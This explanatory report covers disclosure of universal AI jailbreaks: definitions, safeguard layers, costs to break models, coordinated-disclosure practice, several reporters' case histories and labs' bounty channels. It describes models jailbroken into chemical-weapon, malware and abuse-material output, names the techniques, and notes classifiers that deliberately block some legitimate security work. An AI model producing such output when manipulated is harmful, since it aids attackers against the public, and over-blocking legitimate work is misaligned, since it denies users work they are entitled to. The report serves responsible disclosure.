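# Reporting universal jailbreaks to frontier AI labs: channels, fixes and the missing data on replies

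## What is a universal jailbreak, and what does disclosing one involve?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output its developer meant it to refuse, such as help with a chemical weapon or malware. Outsiders keep finding jailbreaks for models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok, formerly called xAI). Someone who finds one can report it privately to the developer, make it public or tell no one. Software vendors and security researchers have faced the same choice for decades and have largely settled on coordinated disclosure, which only partly suits jailbreaks. Under this procedure, the finder tells the affected vendors privately, gives them time to fix the flaw and then publishes.

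### Narrow, universal and cross-model jailbreaks

Under the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a universal jailbreak works reliably whatever the question, whereas a narrow one depends on the details of a particular question or context. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk drawn from two years of testing at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models), Davies (2025) distinguished universal jailbreaks from the single bad answers that make up much of what circulates on social media as jailbreaks. He likened a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing accurate and harmful answers through the many exchanges a dangerous project would take.

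In the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, counted an attack as universal when it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. This threshold is a convention, and it applies within one domain, so a prompt could be universal for cyber requests but useless for biology.

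A jailbreak can also be cross-model, meaning that it works on models from more than one developer with little or no change. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call such flaws "transferable" and write that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in another. Usage is not settled, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use "universal" in the cross-model sense, for flaws that can affect many systems at once. The two properties are worth separating because the range of requests a jailbreak works on affects how much harm it can do, while the number of developers whose models are vulnerable determines how many companies need to hear about it.

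| | Works on one developer's models | Works on several developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful request, or a few similar ones | Narrow jailbreak: one company to tell | Narrow cross-model jailbreak: several companies to tell about a limited gap |
| A wide range of harmful requests | Universal jailbreak: one company to tell about a broad gap | Universal cross-model jailbreak: several companies to tell, and none can close the gap for the others |

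The top row of the grid is not always the mild one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyber tasks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. (Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research-training programme, and Gleave heads FAR.AI.)

### What a jailbreak has to get past

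Developers use several layers of safeguards, starting with refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen prompts and answers and block whatever looks dangerous. Some developers add monitors that check the model's written reasoning before it answers. The outermost layer covers accounts and patterns of use rather than single messages, so an attacker who gets an answer may still lose the account. In its 2026 description of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists access controls, which limit who can use a capability, and offline monitoring, which examines usage afterward.

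These layers vary greatly in how hard they are to beat. Davies's team took about 10 minutes to break one model, using an attack that was already public, and over seven hours to break another released six months later. On a single model, requests about biological misuse took around 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful categories took around 10 minutes. Davies called time-to-break a rough metric, and it presumably depends as much on his team's skill as on the model. He also said the team had broken every model it had tried. He credited the improvement in robustness mainly to targeted investment by the companies, since more capable models were only slightly more robust.

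FAR.AI measured the cost, in dollars, of finding a universal jailbreak. It built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models from mid-2026. Finding an attack that worked across every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks, so an ingenious person can still find a jailbreak that an automated search misses.

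Because of this unevenness, a useful report has to specify where the weakness occurs, which may be in only one domain or one product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that users access one model through many products, versions and modes. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the version, the access route (website, programming interface or third-party product) and the location, since local laws differ. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

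### Coordinated disclosure in software security

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is a long-standing handbook for the software procedure. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988, CERT/CC has worked as a coordinator, an intermediary that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps them agree on timing.

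A case starts when the finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary, with enough detail for somebody else to reproduce it. The vendor should then acknowledge receipt, but this can't be taken for granted. The CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* has separate advice for when a vendor never responds and for when a party stops replying halfway through.

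The vendor's staff then triage the report. They check whether it is in scope and whether they can reproduce the flaw, and rank it against everything else in the queue. The guide treats validation and prioritisation as separate tasks because a vendor can accept a report as valid and still have no engineer free to deal with it. After triage, the vendor fixes the flaw, ideally with a software patch, and the finder can help confirm the fix.

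While this goes on, the parties keep an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say an embargo customarily lasts a few months, and that finders could still share the flaw privately with other affected parties during it. The CERT Coordination Center warns that leaks become more likely with more parties and longer embargoes, and that someone else may find the same flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a strong reason to disclose it sooner.

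When the embargo ends, the vendor, the finder and the coordinator may each publish an advisory, a notice describing the flaw and its fix. The advisory often credits the finder and carries a number from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Customers then install the patch, and their systems stay exposed until they do.

A vendor's vulnerability disclosure policy states what outsiders may report, where to report it, and what the vendor will do in return. A bug bounty also pays for reports that meet its rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such documents at 264 companies with substantial AI products. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% had an unpaid policy, and 36% had no public channel; the rest offered little more than a contact address. These figures cover the AI industry at large rather than frontier labs specifically,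 and a channel for ordinary security flaws may not accept jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, runs a bounty that pays up to $35,000 for each universal jailbreak, and uses a separate form for reports of conventional security flaws.

### Where a jailbreak departs from a software bug

A developer can fix a conventional bug by rewriting the faulty line of code, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned from data. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the remedy may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. A developer can also adjust a classifier. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Widening the band catches more dangerous requests but also turns away more legitimate users.

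Vendors cite this difficulty when they decline reports. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, OpenAI excluded AI issues that "cannot be fixed directly", and Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are compatible, because a developer may be unable to prevent all jailbreaks and still be able to block the reported one, which is all the reporter is asking for.

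A jailbreak's success is also measured as a rate rather than a yes or no. Cattell and colleagues observe that machine-learning models have no clear line between being exploited and not being exploited. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly worthless because everyone expects some errors, but a report of an easy method for evading the filter is valuable. A universal jailbreak is like that evasion method. Finders need statistics to show that they have a method rather than a lucky answer, and Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about model outputs state how often the bad output appears.

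Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often a jailbreak works. A prompt that succeeds on 8 of 10 questions clears FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94% (a 95% confidence interval). A low success rate is not very reassuring either, because an attacker can retry. If a prompt works one time in five and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five times has about a two in three chance of at least one success. A developer that cuts the rate from 80% to 20% has made the attack slower and easier to notice, but whether that counts as a fix depends on how "fixed" is defined.

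Most leading models are hosted on servers that the developer controls, so a fix can reach every user at once without customers installing anything. But Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model cannot readily see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the developer has dealt with it. A finder whose prompt stops working may not know whether the developer acted on the report or happened to update the model.

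Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall those copies, and anyone who holds the weights can, in Davies's words, "remove any guardrails". An embargo is meant to give the developer time for a fix, but once an open-weight model is in circulation, the developer may only be able to improve the next version.

Severity also works differently for jailbreaks, because the potential victims are people outside the system. Security teams usually ask what a flaw does to the vendor's systems or to other customers, and by that test a jailbreak looks harmless. One of Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks is that a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session". This may partly explain why only 3 of the 11 mentions of jailbreaking that Piao and colleagues found in vendors' policies put it in scope.

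A jailbreak's severity depends on the harm it makes possible, which changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been serious. The same output today would rate zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Finally, one finding may affect many vendors at once. The CERT Coordination Center faced an extreme case when it published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The inventors of the method could not fix other people's products, and nobody had a list of those products. The developers affected by a cross-model jailbreak are easy to name, but recipients of AI flaw reports do not share them with other companies by default,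 as Longpre and colleagues describe, so the finder must report to each one. In practice, reports often go to a single vendor, according to Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the university's article *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Coordinators have handled such cases before. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published a vulnerability note on two "systemic jailbreaks" that affected various companies' services.

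### One prompt, five labs

Suppose a researcher, while testing something else, finds a prompt that gets detailed weapons and malware answers from models made by five labs, one of which releases its models' weights. She faces roughly these decisions, in this order.

1. Whether to report at all. CERT/CC's guide treats this as the first decision in any case and accepts that doing nothing is sometimes reasonable. Here, silence leaves the gap open for the next finder.
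2. How much more to test. The labs will want success rates over a spread of questions. Each extra test produces more dangerous text and, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, probing for harmful outputs violates the developers' usage policies.
3. Whether to approach the labs herself or go through a coordinator. If she and the five labs all dealt with one another directly, there would be fifteen separate lines of communication. With a coordinator in the middle there are six, though she then depends on the coordinator agreeing to take the case.
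4. Which lab and which channel to try first. The order matters, because some bounties require a non-disclosure agreement. If she signs one with the first lab, it is unclear whether she may still warn the other four. An ordinary email address binds her to nothing and probably pays nothing.
5. How much to hand over. A lab can reproduce the jailbreak most easily from the full prompt, but every copy she sends is another that could leak.
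6. What embargo to propose. If she publishes when the fastest lab has finished, she exposes the users of the slowest. If she waits for all five, one unresponsive lab can hold up publication indefinitely, so she needs a date after which she will stop waiting.
7. Whether to accept a claim that a lab has fixed the problem. She can run the prompt again, but a lab may have blocked her exact wording and left the technique intact, and finding that out means more testing of the kind that breaks the rules.
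8. What to publish. Too much detail lets others rebuild the prompt, and the open-weight model will remain vulnerable whatever date she picks. Too little leaves the people who rely on these models, and the governments that oversee them, unable to judge how serious the problem was.

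## What happened to researchers who tried to report one?

Rich Barton-Cooper faced most of those decisions in the autumn of 2025, after he found a prompt that jailbroke models from several companies. He has given the fullest public account by an independent researcher of trying to report such a jailbreak. A few other people have described their own attempts, in accounts that vary a lot in detail and in how much others can verify.

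### Barton-Cooper's cross-model jailbreak

In August 2025, Barton-Cooper was working at MATS on monitors, systems meant to detect an AI agent's covert misbehaviour from its outward actions. To produce training examples for them, he had built a tool that generated realistic records of agents misbehaving. On 9 September he wondered whether a bad actor could repurpose the prompt inside the tool, and he tried it that afternoon. Within two or three hours he had a version that reliably got harmful answers from one model. Over roughly three days he confirmed that it worked on three of the four frontier models he tried, without adjusting it for each model.

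He had planned to release the tool's code publicly. If he had done so without this check, anyone could have turned the code into a universal jailbreak with a few hours' work, and the labs would have had no warning.

He began telling the labs that same month. Some had an official route, he reached others informally, and he could not reach some affected labs at all. The official routes differed widely and came with broad, overlapping restrictions, which made it very hard for one outsider to coordinate a disclosure across all the labs.

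The only exchange Barton-Cooper describes in any detail is with SpaceXAI, then still called xAI. The company's bounty programme excludes problems with model behaviour and directs people to report them to safety@x.ai. He wrote to that address in October 2025. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, his message included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one of them a redacted excerpt of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

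Someone may have read the email despite the silence. Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better in later tests than they had in the autumn of 2025. Barton-Cooper thinks SpaceXAI may have acted on this particular jailbreak, though he has no confirmation. If it did, the company fixed a serious flaw without telling the person who had reported it.

With other labs, personal contacts mattered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, and that in their experience they had to contact people on those teams directly to draw attention to a finding. Barton-Cooper works in AI safety research and has connections in the field. An outsider who found the same prompt would have had only the published addresses.

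The results were mixed. Some developers fixed the problem, while others went on releasing new frontier models without addressing it.

Meanwhile, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, independently developed and published a prompt that used similar techniques and worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Barton-Cooper's discovery came slightly earlier. Any embargo carries this risk of rediscovery, and a researcher waiting for a lab to answer can't know how soon someone else will find the same flaw.

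In 2026 Barton-Cooper published a redacted account of how 23 models from seven developers responded to the jailbreak, leaving out the prompt and how its parts fit together. AI safety institutes and affected labs can apply for the full version. He reasoned that every technique was already public, and that both the labs and the public would benefit from knowing which models were vulnerable. He was not sure that publishing was right, because an attacker could use the same results to choose which models to try first. He saw an independent researcher having to settle all this himself as another sign that the reporting system is incomplete.

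His account does not list which labs he wrote to, when and through which channels, or who replied and how long each took. SpaceXAI is the only company whose response to his report he has described. He and Gleave also tried the feedback options inside Google's product, which send no acknowledgement, but they do not say whether they used them to submit this jailbreak. There may be good reasons for these omissions, since people who help informally often prefer not to be named. But for most of the seven developers, readers can't tell whether they replied within a day, took months or never received a report.

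### David Kuszmar and OpenAI

The dates of an earlier case are better documented because a coordinator eventually took it over. In November 2024, AI researcher David Kuszmar found a jailbreak, later nicknamed "Time Bandit", that got ChatGPT-4o to discuss subjects such as malware and weapons.

He went to OpenAI first. The German news site heise online reports in *ChatGPT* that OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for other companies. He decided not to file there because he considered the flaw, and the information it could expose, too sensitive to give to a third party, according to Digitpatrox, a site that reposted an article on the case from the security news outlet BleepingComputer. His worry was reasonable, but Bugcrowd was the only route OpenAI had offered him. Filing there might not have helped anyway, since OpenAI's bug bounty, which opened in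 April 2023, excluded jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*.

Kuszmar then contacted the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other US government agencies, but none of them helped. "For weeks, it felt like I was physically being crushed to death," he told BleepingComputer. In December the outlet tried to contact OpenAI on his behalf and also got no response. It then pointed him to VINCE, the online platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate reports, and CERT/CC reached the company. CISA, which had not helped Kuszmar directly, sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes.

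CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) is the public record of what followed. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. Its staff reproduced the jailbreak. In the note, CERT/CC thanks Kuszmar by name, reports that OpenAI has mitigated the vulnerability, and quotes a company spokesperson who thanked him for disclosing it.

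This report followed the usual procedure for disclosing security flaws more closely than the other jailbreak reports described here. An outside body confirmed the flaw, the vendor had several weeks of private notice, and the finder got public credit.

It is less clear that OpenAI had fixed anything by then. BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked on the morning CERT/CC published, according to SC Media. ChatGPT would remove the offending prompt and then answer it anyway, which CERT/CC had also seen in its own tests. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust, but did not say it had closed this gap. CERT/CC's note lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says CERT/CC had received no statement from the company, perhaps because the spokesperson's comment did not come through the coordination platform. CERT/CC describes the problem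 as "mitigated" but does not explain in its note what OpenAI changed.

OpenAI answered Kuszmar's first message by referring him to Bugcrowd, so Heise online was a little unfair to conclude that the company had apparently ignored the problem for a long time. The referral would count as a success in a tally of replies, even though it brought him no closer to anyone who would fix the flaw.

Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credited Kuszmar with reporting a jailbreak that affected eight AI services.

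### The Ben-Gurion University study

Four researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel had a similar experience with several companies at once. *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) started from a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. Many of the leading models they tested were still vulnerable to it. The researchers developed it into a broader universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tried.

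The researchers reported the jailbreak to several leading providers through official channels, including bug bounties and direct messages. Several companies never responded. Others said such flaws were outside the scope of their bounties and suggested other channels.

The paper calls the response "underwhelming" but does not say how many companies the researchers contacted, which ones did not reply, how long the researchers waited, or whether they tried the alternative channels. The last detail matters for judging the companies that did reply, because a referral to a working safety inbox would have been ordinary triage that the researchers could have followed up, while an address like the one Barton-Cooper wrote to five months after the paper appeared would have sent them an automated reply.

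Fire and colleagues also had less to keep secret than Kuszmar did. The main idea behind their attack had been public for months, so the labs could have learned of it without any report. Their case is therefore evidence of two separate failures, one in how companies watch for public jailbreaks and one in how they receive private reports. The first is easier to check because anyone could have run the Reddit prompt, while readers have only the researchers' summary of the second.

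### A disputed 94 days at Anthropic

*Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (AIM-Nelson, 2026) alleges that Anthropic failed to deal with a universal jailbreak over the 94 days from 17 February to 22 May 2026. It is the most detailed complaint about any single lab, but also among the hardest to verify. The complaint is self-published, and AIM-Nelson is the name of a GitHub account. Despite the words "Cross-Model" in the title, all the models it lists as affected are versions of Claude.

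By AIM-Nelson's count, the reporter tried fourteen channels, six at Anthropic and eight at US regulators and oversight bodies. Anthropic's only human replies were two template messages that a member of its safeguards staff sent sixteen minutes apart on 27 February. The staff member thanked the reporter for "feedback and thoughtful suggestions" in the first and passed the matter to a security team in the second. These replies came eight business days after the report, although AIM-Nelson says Anthropic promises in its policy to respond within three. The reporter allegedly received no reply at all from the model-safety bounty address that Anthropic gives in its automated replies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and AIM-Nelson says the new model had the same flaw and that a second report three days later also went unanswered.

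No independent party has publicly confirmed any of this. The complainant has posted emails and platform responses as evidence of the correspondence, but allows only regulators and Anthropic to verify the jailbreak. This is understandable because the alleged outputs include child sexual abuse material, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether Anthropic neglected a serious flaw or correctly set aside a weak report. There is some reason to suspect the report was weak. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty platforms, dismissed both reports the complainant filed there. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak also got no successful answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models that AIM-Nelson lists as vulnerable. That was a different attack, though, and HackerOne may have dismissed the reports because they were out of scope.

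Even if the record is accurate, its subtitle, "94 Days of Non-Response", is overstated, because Anthropic replied twice, though unhelpfully, and the bounty platform reached a decision. AIM-Nelson also complains that Anthropic never restricted the account used for testing, even though the tests repeatedly produced forbidden content. Other researchers might find this reassuring, since many worry that a lab will ban them for testing its safeguards.

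### Does standing help?

All of these people approached the labs from outside. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has a much stronger position because it tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, tests released models for governments, and has personal contacts at several other labs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that labs listen to FAR.AI as a result, but that its experience has still been uneven. Labs dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and may not act on a given report.

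FAR.AI easily found someone to read its reports, whereas Kuszmar got stuck at that stage. FAR.AI's difficulties began later, when the lab assessed the finding and decided what to do about it. It may be generally true that a well-connected reporter can get past a bad intake system, but that the lab alone still grades the finding and schedules the fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no lab names, dates or examples in this part of their essay. They are arguing for an independent clearing house, which gives them a reason to emphasise what goes wrong. But FAR.AI depends on the labs for some of its access, so Gleave also has a reason to be diplomatic. A reader can't tell which reason influenced the account more.

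The UK AI Security Institute had privileged access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before release, so it didn't need to find a reporting channel. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on policy affecting security research, reports the institute's findings from OpenAI's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing) and a Fortune article. The institute's testers developed universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them.

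OpenAI published the institute's finding itself, in the system card it released with GPT-5.6 Sol's public launch on 9 July 2026. None of the independent reporters got anything comparable. Kuszmar needed a coordinator to publish a note on his jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper had to write his own account. OpenAI launched the model after the White House had approved a wider release, but *Policy Pulse* does not report whether the company had closed the jailbreaks by then. The institute clearly got OpenAI's attention, but it is unknown whether it also got a faster fix than an outsider would have.

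Amazon's experience with Anthropic suggests that government pressure may count for more than the reporter's reputation. According to *Policy Pulse*, Amazon found the jailbreak that led the government to shut down Claude Fable 5, and the government reversed its controls about two and a half weeks later. Anthropic has since opened a programme that accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in that model from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) jailbreaks is still open only to people it has accepted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this difference reflects the strength of outside pressure, because CBRN misuse is no less dangerous than cyber misuse. Their explanation fits the timing, but it rests on one company and one episode.

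Reporting to many AI companies at once can go reasonably well when the flaw is conventional. The security company Wiz found a weakness in six AI coding assistants that could trick users into approving changes to files outside their project. According to *Policy Pulse*, Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Two smaller vendors, Augment and Windsurf, were still working on the problem in July 2026. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, although it had added a related warning to its product nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz published a timeline of each vendor's response.

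No jailbreak reporter has produced a record as complete as Wiz's. Wiz probably did better both because companies know it and because it reported the kind of flaw their security teams exist to handle, though the comparison can't separate the two reasons. But Google and Anthropic evidently have staff who can receive, assess and answer outside reports, so a general inability to deal with outsiders can't explain the difficulty with jailbreaks.

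### How much weight the cases can bear

The accounts differ most in how much anyone besides the reporter has confirmed.

| Reporter | When | Labs contacted | Replies described | Who says so, and what supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuszmar | From late 2024 | OpenAI | A referral at first; thanks after CERT/CC stepped in | Kuszmar, through BleepingComputer; CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak and gives dates |
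| Ben-Gurion University | By May 2025 | "Several", unnamed | Some silent; others said out of scope | Fire and colleagues; no correspondence published |
| Barton-Cooper | From September 2025 | Several; only SpaceXAI's response described | Automated reply from SpaceXAI; no details for the rest | Barton-Cooper and Gleave; no correspondence published |
| AIM-Nelson | February to May 2026 | Anthropic | Two template messages; HackerOne dismissed both reports | AIM-Nelson; emails posted by the reporter, unverified |
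| FAR.AI | No dates given | Several, unnamed | Labs listen but contest severity | Barton-Cooper and Gleave; no examples given |

The Kuszmar case is the only one in which the lab, OpenAI, gave its side. The other labs may have had good reasons for what they did, or may remember events differently.

Nobody can estimate a reply rate from such a collection, because the people in it chose to come forward. Someone whose report went smoothly has little reason to write about it. Suppose one in twenty researchers whose reports are ignored goes public. One published complaint then represents about twenty ignored reports, which is most of the total if the lab received 25 that year but only 2% if it received 1,000. Outsiders know neither the number of reports nor the share of ignored researchers who go public, so they can't tell from a complaint whether the lab usually replies.

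Non-disclosure agreements further distort the public record. Anthropic's CBRN bounty forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, so a researcher who reported one, got paid and saw it fixed may be unable to tell anyone. The same agreements also silence participants who feel badly treated, so it is unclear whether the public cases make the labs look better or worse than they are. Other people never report at all, and so are missing from any count of unanswered reports. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, one commenter on the forum Hacker News, whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, said the work suited their interests but that signing such an agreement was a lot to ask.

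The cases are better evidence that particular routes have failed. One example is enough to show that a published address can return an automated reply to a report of chemical-weapon instructions, and Barton-Cooper's account is specific enough that SpaceXAI could refute it by producing its answer. Kuszmar's case shows that a coordinator can sometimes get through where a researcher and a news outlet could not. His case and the Ben-Gurion study also point to the same fault in how labs direct reports, since in both a company sent the finder elsewhere and nobody made sure that the report arrived.

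## Which reporting channels do the labs offer?

Where to report a jailbreak depends on the model's developer, and often on the kind of harm and whether the developer has admitted the finder to a private programme. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, but only from people they have accepted into these programmes. Anthropic also takes unpaid reports from anyone. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, and SpaceXAI directs them to an email address. Meta and Microsoft run bounties for flaws in their AI products, but the terms cover few jailbreaks. None of the six appears to promise a reply time that clearly applies to jailbreak reports.

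### Anthropic

Anthropic offers the most reporting channels, but only its biology bounty, which runs on HackerOne, pays. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk fields, including CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. In the spring of 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for attacks on CBRN topics that got past classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). The maximum is now $35,000, but the current terms mention only biological threats. A jailbreak for chemical weapons may therefore not qualify, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme as a CBRN bounty.

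To take part, a researcher applies online, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Successful applicants sign an NDA and join through HackerOne. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its latest model, with the classifiers live at the time. Participants look for one technique that makes the model answer those questions, and they can submit it at any time. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

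Anthropic said in 2025 that it kept the bounty invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. This is reasonable, because a small group of vetted people will send fewer reports and presumably better ones. A large open programme attracts many reports that lead nowhere. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company received nearly 10,000 reports that year across all its products and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%. But an invitation-only bounty does not suit someone who comes across a jailbreak while working on something else, as Barton-Cooper did.

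For cyber jailbreaks, by contrast, Anthropic runs an open programme for Claude Fable 5, also on HackerOne. It requires no NDA but pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other vendors.

Anthropic announced the programme with a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block, so researchers can roughly tell what is worth reporting. The classifiers are meant to stop ransomware, other malware and the sabotage of physical systems such as power and water. They are also meant to stop some work that security professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. The classifiers do not cover captcha solving, cheating in games,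 scams that involve no malware, or getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation).

The safety margin is a grey area between the two. It includes low-risk tasks such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which Anthropic says it does not find highly concerning. A researcher who gets past the classifiers only for these tasks has found a real gap, but Anthropic probably won't hurry to close it. The programme covers only one model, so a cyber jailbreak that works on an older Claude model has to be reported elsewhere.

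### Was there nowhere to report a CBRN jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a help page dated 16 March 2026, links to a form where people can submit universal jailbreaks for biological threats "that you've identified". The page mentions no application, payment or reply time. It seems to conflict with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim, made on 3 August 2026, that a researcher outside the bounties "has nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers".

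Anthropic was already offering the form in the same words in June 2025, and the help page was still up on 2 June 2026, two months before the essay appeared. The form may have closed by August, but Anthropic also took reports by email. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which was online on 27 July 2026, a week before the essay, Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at usersafety@anthropic.com and asks for enough detail to replicate them. The policy does not limit these reports to biology, so a chemical or nuclear jailbreak could go there too.

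Taken literally, then, the claim is wrong about Anthropic, because an outsider could send the company a CBRN jailbreak without joining anything. The claim is easier to defend if it is mainly about reporting "safely". In the same policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days and not to take legal action over research that follows the policy. But it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and content issues from the policy's scope, then invites jailbreak reports by email in the next paragraph. A researcher can't tell whether either promise covers those emailed reports. It would have been more accurate for Barton-Cooper and Gleave to write that Anthropic accepts such reports from outsiders but commits to very little in return.

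Anthropic promises only to acknowledge a report within three days, which an automated email could do. It makes no promise about when a person will assess the report. AIM-Nelson complains that Anthropic missed the three-day deadline, but that promise may not have covered jailbreaks.

A researcher could easily overlook the form or think it was meant for someone else. When Anthropic announced the route in May 2025, it said the route was for jailbreaks "found on public platforms or forums, such as social media", so someone with a private discovery could reasonably have concluded that it did not apply to them. Anthropic also gives a different email address for jailbreaks, modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, in the May 2026 rules of its security bounty. It does not explain how that address differs from usersafety@anthropic.com, so a cautious reporter would write to both.

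### OpenAI

Until July 2026, OpenAI sought biology jailbreaks through temporary campaigns. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers had to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users, answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions, all on biology, and the prompt had to work from a clean chat without setting off moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get all five answers and could give smaller awards for partial success.

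The program covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool, so a jailbreak found in the ordinary ChatGPT app did not qualify unless it also worked in Codex Desktop. Applications were open from 23 April to 22 June. OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to test it) and also considered new applicants.

On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 went out of scope after 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA. These terms still applied on 29 October. The change removes one of the main drawbacks of a short campaign, where anyone who finds a jailbreak after the deadline is too late to submit it. It doesn't help people whom OpenAI turns down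 or whose jailbreaks concern something other than biology.

OpenAI also has a more general Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March 2026. It excludes jailbreaks and points researchers to OpenAI's private campaigns instead. The program covers other problems, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack someone else's AI agent. A prompt injection has to work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI can evidently assess flaws that work only some of the time, so it can't be excluding jailbreaks only because they, too, sometimes fail.

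A reporter might try an exception in OpenAI's rules, under which the company may reward other flaws, case by case, if they offer "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks it does not want are mild: the model uses rude language or repeats something that is easy to find with a search engine. Detailed weapons guidance is very different from both. But the people a chemical weapon would hurt are mostly not ChatGPT users, and a reporter outside the company may struggle to show that a discrete fix exists, so nobody could count on the exception in advance.

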